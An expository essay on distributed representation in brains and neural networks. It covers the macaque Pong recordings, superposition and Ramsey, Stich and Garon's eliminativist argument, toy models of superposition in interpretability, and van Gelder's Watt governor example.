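# Distributed representation without privileged elements

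## Representations, their vehicles and what a privileged element would be

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an inner state or structure that stands in for something and guides behaviour accordingly. For instance, a rat may return to food it cannot see because some pattern in its brain stands in for the place. Explanations of this kind usually assume that an investigator could, at least in principle, identify the part that represents. Since the late 1980s, philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists have studied systems that challenge this assumption, in which many tightly coupled causes produce the behaviour and no part stands out as the bearer of a given content. Some of them argue that the representation is distributed. On this view, its vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content, is a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many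 such patterns. Others conclude that such systems do not represent at all, or that only the whole creature does.

### A monkey and a hidden ball

Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded brain activity in two monkeys while they played a version of the video game Pong. A ball crosses a screen from left to right, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom wall, and the monkey uses a joystick to move a paddle up or down to meet it at the right-hand edge. The ball passes behind a large rectangle before it reaches that edge. In an earlier study of humans and monkeys playing the same game (Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri, 2022, *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables can mimic...*), the ball was visible for about 1.2 seconds on average and hidden for about 0.9. Monkeys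 coped with starting positions and speeds they had never seen, so they had not simply memorised which movement goes with which picture.

The recordings covered 1,889 neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area that matters for timing. Hardly any of these cells seemed to represent the ball's position individually. Their firing varied considerably with time but only weakly with the ball's position, and the population mixed information about the ball, the eyes and the hand. Yet one fixed weighted sum of the population's activity recovered the ball's position well, with a correlation of 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically (1 would be perfect). The same weights worked whether the ball was visible or hidden. After the team controlled statistically for eye and hand movements, the correlation still exceeded 0.6.

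If the monkey's brain represents the ball's position, we can ask what in the brain does the representing. In the area that the team recorded, nobody could single out a cell that represented the ball's height. This result does not rule out more specialised cells elsewhere, since earlier studies had found single cells in other frontal and parietal areas that respond to the speed or direction of unseen movement.

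Success at the game also doesn't show that the monkeys track the ball while it is hidden. The same researchers trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another, to play the game. Networks that only had to intercept the ball could compute its end point from what was visible early on, without tracking it behind the rectangle. Other networks also had to report the ball's hidden position. The more accurately the hidden position could be decoded from a network's activity, the more closely that activity resembled the monkeys' neural activity, and decoding accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance. This is fair evidence that the monkeys do track the hidden ball, but it is correlational, because nobody altered the neural activity to see whether the monkeys then misplaced the paddle.

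### Content, vehicle and error

According to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, representations have meaning and are physically realised, which gives them causal powers. The content of a representation is what it is about or what it represents as being the case, for example that the ball is now near the top of the screen. Its vehicle is the physical state, part or process that carries that content. The two need not match piece for piece. One vehicle may help to carry many contents, and a content that can be stated in one word may need thousands of cells to carry it.

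A privileged element is a part or state that an investigator can single out from the other causes of a behaviour as the one that carries a given content. Andy Clark (1998) describes a likely example in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*. When a person reaches for something, signals about the arm's position take between 200 and 500 milliseconds to become usable, but the person corrects the movement within the first 70. Engineers who face similar delays in chemical plants install an emulator, a circuit that uses the system's previous state and the command just issued to predict the feedback that will arrive later. Clark cites evidence that circuitry running through the cerebellum does this for the arm. He adds Rick Grush's conjecture that the same circuitry, running on its own, produces the imagery athletes use to rehearse a movement. If so, an investigator can single out this circuitry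 as the part that models the arm.

Anything with content can misrepresent the world, that is, represent it as being some way it is not. A good account of representation has to allow for this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three ways in which their fields use the word "representation". On the most permissive use, any inner state that depends statistically on something in the world represents it. A heart rate then represents excitement, and misrepresentation is impossible. For example, someone who puts on prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes, will reach to the left for an object on the right. But the visual system still carries just as much information about where the object is, so measuring that information would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, if a brain region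 responds in exactly the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, its activity, considered only as information, reliably indicates "face or socket" and is never in error.

A stricter usage requires the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the creature's goals, in a format that some later process could read, or both. If the task is to recognise other people, the response to the socket becomes a mistake. Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The retina's signals contain the identity of an object, but it takes a good deal of further processing to make that identity easy to extract. The strictest usage requires the system to use the state. There is evidence of such use for the brain region that responds to faces, because electrical stimulation there produces face-like percepts and damage impairs the recognition of faces.

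A definition of representation that mentions the guidance of behaviour requires that the information actually be used. The weighted sum in the Pong study shows only that information about the ball is present and that a simple process could read it. Rajalingham and colleagues express the same reservation about another of their findings. They could predict where the ball would end up from neural activity soon after the ball began to move, but decoding alone could not show whether the monkeys relied on that prediction.

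Even after researchers establish that a system uses a representation, its content may remain unsettled. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still dispute whether the content is a fly, food or a moving speck. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that there is still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning. Finding a representation's vehicle is a separate problem, in addition to this older one.

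### Standing in for what is absent

In *Representational Genera* (1991), the philosopher John Haugeland proposed three conditions for representation, which much of the later dispute takes as its starting point. First, the system must adjust its behaviour to features of the world that are not always present to it. Second, something else must stand in for those features and guide the system's behaviour. Third, the stand-in must belong to a general scheme in which related states can stand for related things.

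*Representing Plants* (The Brains Blog, 2017) reproduces a passage in which Haugeland applies the first condition to plants that turn their leaves to follow the sun. He argues that they need not represent the sun, because the sun itself can guide the turning. The third condition excludes gastric juices. A stomach may secrete juices suited to a meal before the food arrives, but the secretion does not belong to a wider scheme of stand-ins. The monkey is a good candidate under the first two conditions. The ball is out of sight for most of a second, and something must guide the paddle during that time, even if it is only a plan that the monkey formed while it could still see the ball.

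Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turned the idea of standing in for the absent into a quantity. They began from the thought that a camera's inner states match the scene in front of it perfectly and yet represent nothing, because the sensor fixes them completely. What counts is information about the world that the inner states hold over and above what the sensors hold at that moment. With E for the environment, S for the sensors and M for the inner states, their measure R comes to

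R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment given the sensor readings, and the second is the uncertainty given both the sensor readings and the inner states. If an approaching block is equally likely to be large or small given the sensor readings, and knowing the inner states as well removes that uncertainty, R for the block's size is one bit.

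The team tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so most readings fitted either size of block, and the agent had to combine readings from at least two moments. The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, networks of logic gates and ordinary artificial neural networks, with 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each. R rose in both, but its final value correlated with success at the task only in the logic-gate networks (a correlation of 0.55). R also shares a weakness with all measures of the amount of information, since inner states that systematically swapped large and small would score as high as correct ones.

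Clark also distinguishes between weak and strong stand-ins. An inner resource is a weak stand-in for something if it carries information about the thing and helps to control behaviour. It is a strong stand-in if it can also control appropriate behaviour when the thing is absent or does not exist. Cells in a rat's parietal cortex that register which way its head is facing and help it to run a maze may be only weak stand-ins. Planning next year's holiday requires strong ones. He thinks that strong stand-ins are the clearest cases of inner representation, and that arguments against representation therefore fail if all their examples involve continuous contact with the environment.

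Many philosophers give special weight to structural representations, whose internal relations mirror relations among the things they represent. Morgan argues that plants and other systems without minds also have structural representations, and that having one therefore cannot be what makes a system mental.

### Who represents, and by what means

Clark takes it as "a given" that people represent the world. They think about absent friends and possible futures, and to think about something is to represent it to oneself. Whether they do this by means of inner representations is a separate, empirical question. To a first approximation, he states the hypothesis as the claim that distinct and identifiable inner resources have the role of standing in for specific things. This could turn out to be false of creatures that think perfectly well.

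Clark takes the idea of such a creature from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who calls it a post-Cartesian agent. It knows things, has beliefs and desires, and acts for reasons, but it has no inner representations. Clark does not believe that humans are like this, but the description is coherent and helps distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. We can ascribe content to an animal ("The monkey knows roughly where the ball is") or to something inside it ("This pattern of firing represents where the ball is"). The second claim needs its own evidence.

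### State spaces and coupling

Much of the case against inner vehicles uses the vocabulary of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time. A playground swing, for example, has an angle and a speed at any moment. These are its state variables, the quantities that change as it moves. The length of the chains also affects the motion but stays fixed, so it is a parameter. If distance across a sheet of paper stands for angle and distance up it stands for speed, every condition the swing could be in is a point on the sheet. The sheet is the swing's state space, and the swing's motion over time is a path on it, which spirals inward as friction brings the swing to rest.

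When a child stands on the seat of a swing and pumps, the swing's effective length is no longer fixed. The child changes it by crouching and rising, and times each crouch by the swing's position. The child and the swing are coupled because each affects how the other changes. Clark's example is a pair of ballroom dancers, whose steps continuously influence and respond to each other. Mathematically, the state variables of each system act as parameters of the other.

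A brain also has a state space, with one dimension for every cell. A space of 1,889 dimensions is impossible to picture, but two imaginary cells can show the principle. The first fires at a rate equal to the ball's height plus the hand's height, and the second at a rate equal to the ball's height minus the hand's. Neither rate alone is enough to determine the ball's height, because a high rate in the first cell could come from a high ball or a high hand. Half the sum of the two rates gives the ball's height, and half the difference gives the hand's. The ball's height corresponds to a direction in the state space that runs diagonally between the two cells' axes. A weighted sum like the one in the Pong study picks out a direction of this kind.

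### Four claims to keep apart

Writers who doubt that a system has representing parts may have any of the following in mind:

1. No single unit carries the content.
2. No group of parts carries it.
3. No state of the whole system carries it.
4. Nothing has content at all.

The claim about single units is the mildest. Evidence from the monkeys' frontal cells supports it for one area and one content. In the agents that Marstaller and colleagues evolved, some nodes mostly held information about one feature of the block and others about several, and the researchers describe representations as generally "smeared" over nodes. They point out that two nodes together can hold more information about a feature than the sum of what each holds alone. None of this counts against representation, because a group of cells or nodes can be the vehicle.

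To deny that any group of parts carries the content, one must also show that no group has a role of its own that an investigator could separate from the rest of the activity. The Pong study does not show this, because the cells it sampled are themselves a group. Clark takes seriously the worry that inner vehicles may be too spread out in space and time to isolate, but he leaves it to future research and expects that dynamical analysis may help to find them.

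Even if no group qualifies, the state of the whole system at a moment, or its path over time, might still carry the content. Someone who rejects that too gives up inner vehicles altogether but can still say that the animal knows where the ball is, as in the case of the post-Cartesian agent.

The claim that nothing has content belongs to a different dispute. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich separates two theses of eliminativism, the view that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is mistaken. The weaker thesis is that beliefs and desires will play no part in a mature theory of what causes human behaviour, and the stronger is that they do not exist. Even if the stronger thesis is true, scientists could still posit other states that do have content. A discovery about tangled causes would imply that nothing has content only with the added premise that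 content requires an inner vehicle, which defenders of the post-Cartesian agent deny.

How far down the list an argument reaches depends on how the causes are entangled, which can happen in four main ways. Several contents may share the same units or connections, with none reserved for any one content, which researchers call superposition. Influence may run in a feedback loop, as between a steam engine and the Watt governor that steadies its speed. It may extend beyond the nervous system into the body and surroundings, which bears on what the philosopher Michael Wheeler calls homuncularity, the useful division of a system into communicating subsystems that each have a well-defined subtask. Or the parts may keep changing one another, so that each part's contribution at any moment depends on how the others are affecting it.

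## Contents spread over shared units and connections

A system can lack privileged elements because each of its parts does several jobs. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compares this arrangement in artificial neural networks with the most straightforward design, called a local representation, which has one unit for each thing the network represents. A local network might have one unit for chimpanzees, one for gorillas and one for onions, and anyone with the wiring plan could read off what it currently represents. In a distributed representation, chimpanzees and gorillas would instead be different patterns of activity over the same units.

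Local and distributed networks behave differently when they learn something new, for example that chimpanzees like onions. In a local network, learning this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit, which doesn't affect what the network represents about gorillas unless the designer adds another process. In a distributed network, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, so changing the connections from the chimpanzee pattern also alters the effects of the gorilla pattern, and the new fact automatically spreads to gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the link weakens between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share.

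A distributed network can still have parts with separate roles. Hinton and colleagues expect the brain to use different modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. In their example, one group of units holds the pattern for the one who likes something, and another holds the pattern for what is liked. An investigator could identify the group that represents the liker, but not a single unit that represents chimpanzees.

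### Coarse coding

Coarse coding is a form of distributed representation in which each unit responds to a broad range of cases and the ranges overlap. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a screen. A local scheme could divide the screen into small squares and give each square its own unit. With 100 units, the grid is ten squares wide, so the network can distinguish only ten positions from left to right. In a coarse code, each unit responds to a large circle that overlaps with others. Each active unit locates the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie in the small patch where the circles of all the active units overlap.

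Hinton and colleagues measured the accuracy of such a code by how often the set of active units changes as the dot moves across the screen in a straight line. The set changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. The line crosses more edges if there are more circles or if the circles are larger. For a feature with k dimensions, n units and zones of radius r, the accuracy a follows

a ∝ n r^(k−1).

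In coarse coding, each unit responds to any feature value within a certain radius of its center. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge segment at some position and orientation in space, doubling this radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate with the same number of units. The accuracy of a local scheme, which uses a separate unit for each distinguishable value, grows only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. However, coarse coding fails when several encoded points lie close together, because the active units could correspond to more than one combination of points. It also suits only tasks in which nearby points should have similar effects, since they activate nearly the same units.

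Coarse coding still has some privileged elements, because each unit has its own content, namely that the dot is somewhere in that unit's circle. Only the dot's exact position has no unit dedicated to it.

### Distribution as superposition

Tim van Gelder asked what all the things researchers call "distributed" have in common. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* sets out the answer he gave in "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991). (PDP is parallel distributed processing, the research programme Hinton and colleagues belonged to.) Some people call a representation distributed merely because it extends over many units. But a picture also extends over a sheet of paper, and each patch of paper shows its own patch of the scene. Some psychologists think mental images are laid out over the cortex in this way. Such an image uses many cells, but an investigator could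 still say which cells represent the top left corner.

Van Gelder therefore proposed a stronger condition, superposition, which requires the same resources to represent different contents. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had described the result as a single point in the space of representations that represents many contents at once. The resources may be units, if several items are patterns of activity over the same group, or connections, if one set of connection strengths stores several associations. Superposition comes in degrees because some contents may use only part of the resources. The degree also depends on what an investigator counts as a resource.

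This definition still covers some ordinary cases. LibreTexts gives the example of a network that represents each concept by a set of features. A unit that stands for "has fur" helps represent dogs, cats and many other animals, so dogs and cats share a resource. Yet the unit has a clear content, and traditional models of memory also describe concepts as sets of features. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition and says that the two are in tension. In composition, a pattern is spread out because it combines several features, each of which may have its own unit. Only superposition leaves the features themselves without their own units.

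Van Gelder later became less sure of his approach, allowing in the encyclopedia-style entry *Distributed vs. local representation* that a definition based on which resources correspond to which items might miss what is essential to distribution. Still, his definition identifies the property that poses a problem for privileged elements.

### Two memories in eight connections

A network with four input units and two output units is enough to show how superposition works. Each output unit multiplies every input by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. Suppose we want the network to store two memories. Memory A pairs the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with the output (1, 1), and memory B pairs the input (1, −1, 1, −1) with the output (1, −1). A simple learning rule stores each memory by adding to every connection a quarter of the product of the values at its two ends.

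| | Connections to the first output | Connections to the second output |
|---|---|---|
| Added for memory A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Added for memory B | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The total strengths reproduce both memories perfectly. If we present (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the first output is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, and so is the second. But no connection belongs to A or B alone, because each memory contributed to all eight. Four of the connections have a strength of zero only because the two contributions cancel. If we damage the network by setting its first connection to zero, the first output falls from 1 to 0.5 for both memories, so A's input produces (0.5, 1) and B's produces (0.5, −1).

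The two memories do not interfere because their inputs are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them value by value and adding the products gives zero. Hinton and colleagues note that orthogonal patterns always prevent interference, but that they also prevent the automatic generalisation that let us infer things about gorillas from chimpanzees. Suppose we use the same rule to add a third memory, which pairs (1, 1, 1, −1) with (−1, 1). Its input is not orthogonal to A's, so A's input now produces (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 1).

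In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argues that this kind of overlap causes networks to lose what they learned earlier unless someone keeps retraining them on it, and that reducing the overlap reduces the forgetting. Andy Clark concludes more generally in *Superpositional connectionism* that two systems that currently give the same answers may store them differently. The difference is easiest to see while the systems are learning or when someone trains them on a new task.

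The connection strengths in the example do not by themselves determine which items the network stores, or even whether the items share connections. The same eight connections store a different pair of memories equally well, turning (1, 0, 1, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) into (0, 1). If these are the memories, they are not superposed, because the first depends only on connections to the first output and the second only on connections to the second. Setting the very first connection to zero then spoils one memory and leaves the other intact. To settle both questions, we need further facts, such as what the network learned from or which inputs it receives in use.

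Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a general method for representing something with structure, such as a sentence. The method multiplies a pattern for each role by a pattern for whatever fills it and adds up the results, much as the learning rule above multiplies inputs by outputs. The patterns can be spread over any number of units. Local schemes are special cases in which each role or filler has a unit to itself, so there is no sharp boundary between local and distributed schemes.

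### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

Superposition became a philosophical problem when Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that it casts doubt on whether beliefs exist. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan calls their argument the most widely debated one from connectionism to eliminativism.

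Ramsey and colleagues start from the claim that we ordinarily take beliefs to be "functionally discrete", to have content, and to cause behaviour and other beliefs because they are discrete states with that content. They call this combination propositional modularity. A belief is functionally discrete only if a person can gain it, lose it or act on it separately from other beliefs. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

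Their other example is about causes. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both.

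In a semantic network, a traditional model of memory, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the relevant concepts, so a researcher can delete one proposition without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, that does not seem to work this way. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The inputs encoded ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training continued until the output exceeded 0.9 for every true sentence and fell below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither sentence was in its training set.

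Network A thus stores the information that dogs have fur. But every answer involves many weights, which also store other sentences, and Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of the network that represented this fact in particular. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition helped cause a given answer.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would appear as one extra node. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. Networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists would differ just as much. They inferred that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. We ordinarily treat people who believe that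 dogs have fur as a natural group about whom we can make predictions. If human memory resembles these networks, nothing in its mechanism unites that group.

They conclude that if models of this kind turn out to give the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, does not exist. They do not claim that the models are correct. Their conclusion also requires that the models compete with traditional theories of memory, instead of describing the hardware on which a traditional memory runs. Hinton and colleagues would not fully accept that the models compete in this way. They present distributed representations as a way of implementing schemes like semantic networks, although they add that these more abstract descriptions may capture only the coarse features of what the underlying networks do.

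### Can separate beliefs share connections?

The inference from "no separate part" to "no separate cause" is questionable. In the network with eight connections, memories A and B have no separate parts, but we can still ask how much each contributed to an answer, because each connection's total strength is the sum of what the two memories added. When we present A's input, the changes made for A produce the whole output (1, 1), while those made for B add up to zero. When we present (1, 0, 1, 0), A contributes (0.5, 0.5) and B contributes (0.5, −0.5), so both play a role. Common sense recognises the same possibilities, one cause or both, in Clouseau's case.

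We can also make the network forget A alone, as Henry forgot about his keys, by subtracting 0.25 from every connection. A's input then produces (0, 0), while B's still produces (1, −1). A memory can therefore be functionally discrete while sharing every connection with another.

This example does not refute the argument about Networks A and B. Both networks have hidden units, and training repeatedly adjusts their connections in response to all the sentences, so the final strengths need not be a sum of separate contributions. In the example, the answers about A and B also depend on first deciding, from the network's history, that it stores A and B. But the example shows that shared connections are not enough for Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which also requires that no method can separate the contributions of different propositions.

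Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that the propositions in their networks may have a separate but hidden code. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over a computer's memory, so that casual inspection would never reveal where the sentence is, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. They concede that they cannot rule out such a code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but reply that critics must provide some reason to expect one.

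Some trained networks contain fairly local parts even though no one designed them that way, which is some reason to check each network instead of assuming that its contents are spread over shared units. LibreTexts describes work by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out what each unit did, and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it. Ramsey and colleagues report no comparable test of the four hidden units in Network A.

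### Activation patterns, clusters and dispositions

Other critics suggest particular places to look for discrete beliefs, such as the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which we can treat as a point in four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, so the point might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last even when we are thinking about something else. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and each pattern disappears with the next input.

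This seems right about long-standing beliefs. Network A also produces a pattern for "Cats have gills", which it classifies as false, so the pattern that a sentence produces cannot be the belief that the sentence is true. At most, it could represent the sentence that the network is currently evaluating.

Whether the network accepts or rejects a sentence depends on where the sentence's point lies. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, so after training, the points for the true sentences must all lie on one side of a boundary and the points for the false ones on the other. This suggests looking for discreteness in clusters of hidden states instead of single states. The cluster for true sentences is easy to distinguish and has a definite effect on the output, but ten different propositions share it, so its content can only be something like "true". Smaller clusters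 might separate sentences about fish from sentences about dogs and cats. Those clusters might then represent kinds of animal, which are constituents of beliefs and not whole beliefs.

Clusters weaken the argument that the networks have nothing in common, because two networks can have quite different connection strengths and still group the same sentences in similar ways. Ramsey and colleagues emphasise differences in the weights and biases (a bias is a fixed amount added to a unit's input), but these don't settle whether Networks A and B organise their hidden states alike.

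A last suggestion is that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when it receives the sentence. A disposition persists even when nothing triggers it, as a sugar cube remains soluble when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept this but object that the dispositions are not independent causes. They all depend on the same connections, so it is hard to see what it would mean for the disposition concerning the train to be active in Clouseau's reasoning while the one concerning the hotel was not. The idea has a meaning for the simple network with eight connections, but nobody has shown that it extends to networks like those of Ramsey and colleagues. A defender of belief could instead deny, as some dispositional accounts do, that common sense requires beliefs to act one at a time.

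Of the three suggestions, dispositions are the best candidates for lasting beliefs, and patterns of activity are better candidates for passing thoughts. Clusters mainly help support the claim that different believers have something in common. None of the three shows that Network A has one discrete cause for each proposition. But the networks are also doubtful models of a person. We can tell Henry where the keys are and he will remember it without relearning everything else he knows, whereas Network B had to be trained on the whole list. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the connectionist side has some arguments in its favor, and that their conditional claim would remain true even if such models turned out to be wrong. They are right about the conditional, but if the models are wrong, it gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

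### More features than units

A network that represents more things than it has units must share units among them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, the networks gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlapped, so reading one feature picked up some interference from others, but the interference did little harm because the features rarely occurred together. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how far the result applied to real networks.

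These researchers use "superposition" more narrowly than van Gelder, to mean representing more features than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a unit can respond to several features without superposition in this sense. The two imaginary cells in the previous section are an example, since each cell mixes two contents but each content has its own direction.

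How much the features interfere depends on the decoder, the process that reads them back. Suppose a unit holds the value of one feature minus the value of another, and neither value is ever negative. If the unit's value is 3, a decoder that replaces negative numbers with 0 will output 3 for the first feature, and one that reverses the sign first will output 0 for the second. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are present together. If both have the value 3, they cancel, and both outputs are 0. Shi and colleagues show that as two such features become rarer, a decoder of this type recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder, which can only multiply and add, still misses at least half of the variance in each. In larger networks, a linear decoder that works for every combination of features needs a number of units nearly proportional to the square of the number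 of features present. More elaborate decoders need a number proportional to the number of features present, up to a logarithmic factor.

Recent work describes in more detail the interference that sharing causes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial phase, in which the represented features overlap and the network drops others, from a full phase, in which the network represents every feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this interference as distortion that comes with extra capacity, much as compressing a photograph saves space but loses some detail.

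Researchers don't know the features of a large trained network in advance, so they have to find both the features and their directions. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a few directions at a time. This work amounts to a search for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find, although most of it looks for features of the current input rather than stored beliefs. Methods that split the trained weights into components come closer to studying stored beliefs.

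The results do not yet settle the matter. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones. A direction that fits a verbal description may still have no effect on the network's behaviour, so researchers have to alter it and see whether that behaviour changes. The number of features researchers find also depends on their own choices, and one feature may split into several finer ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that every network has a single correct division into features. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, and expect different divisions to suit different purposes.

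### What sharing rules out

When several contents share every unit and connection in a network, no unit or connection is the vehicle of one content alone. We also can't always tell what a network stores by inspecting its connections, because the same connection strengths may fit more than one set of memories. If how we divide the network also depends on an investigator's purposes, even a useful division may not identify the only vehicles.

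Even when contents share units and connections, a group of units may still carry a particular content as a pattern of activity, a direction in the group's state space, or a separable component of its connection strengths. Whether any of these has its own causal role is an empirical question, and in simple networks some do. Neither superposition nor the comparison of Networks A and B shows that the contributions of different contents are inseparable.

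## Feedback between a system and what it controls: the Watt governor

A system can also influence the thing it controls and be influenced by it in return. The best-known example in philosophy is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used on his steam engines in 1787, according to Leine's *The Watt Governor* (2004). Tim van Gelder, whose definition of distribution appeared in the previous section, popularized the example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), where he argued that the governor works without representations and that minds might too.

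The governor keeps an engine running at a steady speed as its steam supply and workload vary. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the example of an engine that drives several looms. If the mill adds another loom, the engine slows down and disrupts the looms already running, unless someone lets in more steam. A worker could do this by hand but might react too slowly.

Watt's device has an upright spindle that turns in step with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, with a metal ball at the end of each. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle, the valve that admits steam, closing it as the arms rise and opening it as they fall. The engine therefore gets less steam when it speeds up and more when it slows down. Engineers call this negative feedback, because a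 change in speed has effects that counteract it.

### Regulation with and without calculation

Van Gelder compares Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor, which would do the same job by repeating a procedure:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, start again. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and work out the throttle setting that would change it by that amount.
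4. Adjust the throttle and start again.

A governor like this must represent the speed, for example as a number in memory, in order to make the comparison and the calculations. It also divides into modules with separate tasks. Van Gelder thinks that representation, computation, a repeated sequence of steps and a division into modules usually occur together. Watt's device has no sequence of steps, because the arms move while the engine's speed is changing and the throttle moves with them.

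The governor shows that a task that seems to require measurement and calculation can be done by other means. Critics dispute van Gelder's further claim that nothing in the governor represents the engine's speed; the angle of the arms is the obvious candidate for such a representation.

### How the angle depends on the speed

Van Gelder describes the motion of the arms with the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

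θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the engine's speed. The constant n reflects the gearing between engine and spindle, so the spindle turns at speed nω. The arms have length l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction at the hinges. The left side is the arms' acceleration. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the inward effect of gravity, and the third is the friction that slows the arms whichever way they move.

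Suppose an engineer disconnects the throttle and holds the engine at a fixed speed until the arms come to rest. Their velocity and acceleration are then zero, so the first two terms on the right must be equal. Unless the arms hang straight down, we can divide both by sin θ, which gives

cos θ = g/(l(nω)²).

If the arms are half a metre long, a spindle speed of 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute) gives a resting angle of about 38°, and a speed of 6 gives about 57°. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the formula applies only above about 4.4 radians per second. At any lower speed the arms hang straight down, so their angle doesn't show how slowly the spindle is turning.

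While the arms are moving, the same angle can occur at different spindle speeds. If the engineer suddenly raises the speed from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms pass through 45° as they rise from 38° to 57°. If the engineer then suddenly lowers the speed to 5 again, the arms pass through 45° on the way down. The arms can therefore be at 45° when the speed is 5, 6, or about 5.3, the speed at which they would rest at that angle.

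The missing information is in the arms' motion. For any angle between 0° and 90°, we can rearrange the equation to recover the speed:

(nω)² = (d²θ/dt² + r dθ/dt + (g/l) sin θ)/(cos θ sin θ).

Without friction, arms at 45° accelerate outwards at about 4.1 radians per second squared if the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, and inwards at about 1.4 if it turns at 5. An observer who measured the arms' velocity and acceleration as well as their angle could always work out how fast the engine was turning. But the throttle's position depends only on the angle, so this extra information does not affect the throttle's position.

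When the engineer reconnects the throttle, the engine's speed varies with the throttle, and so with the angle, instead of being fixed from outside. The governor and the engine are now coupled, like the child and the swing.

### Does a lagging angle still stand in for the speed?

Van Gelder, like Haugeland, thinks that a representation must stand in for something, and he denies that the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed. He argues that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough, and that the two do not correlate properly anyway. The angle lags behind the speed except at equilibrium, and it affects the throttle throughout the lag.

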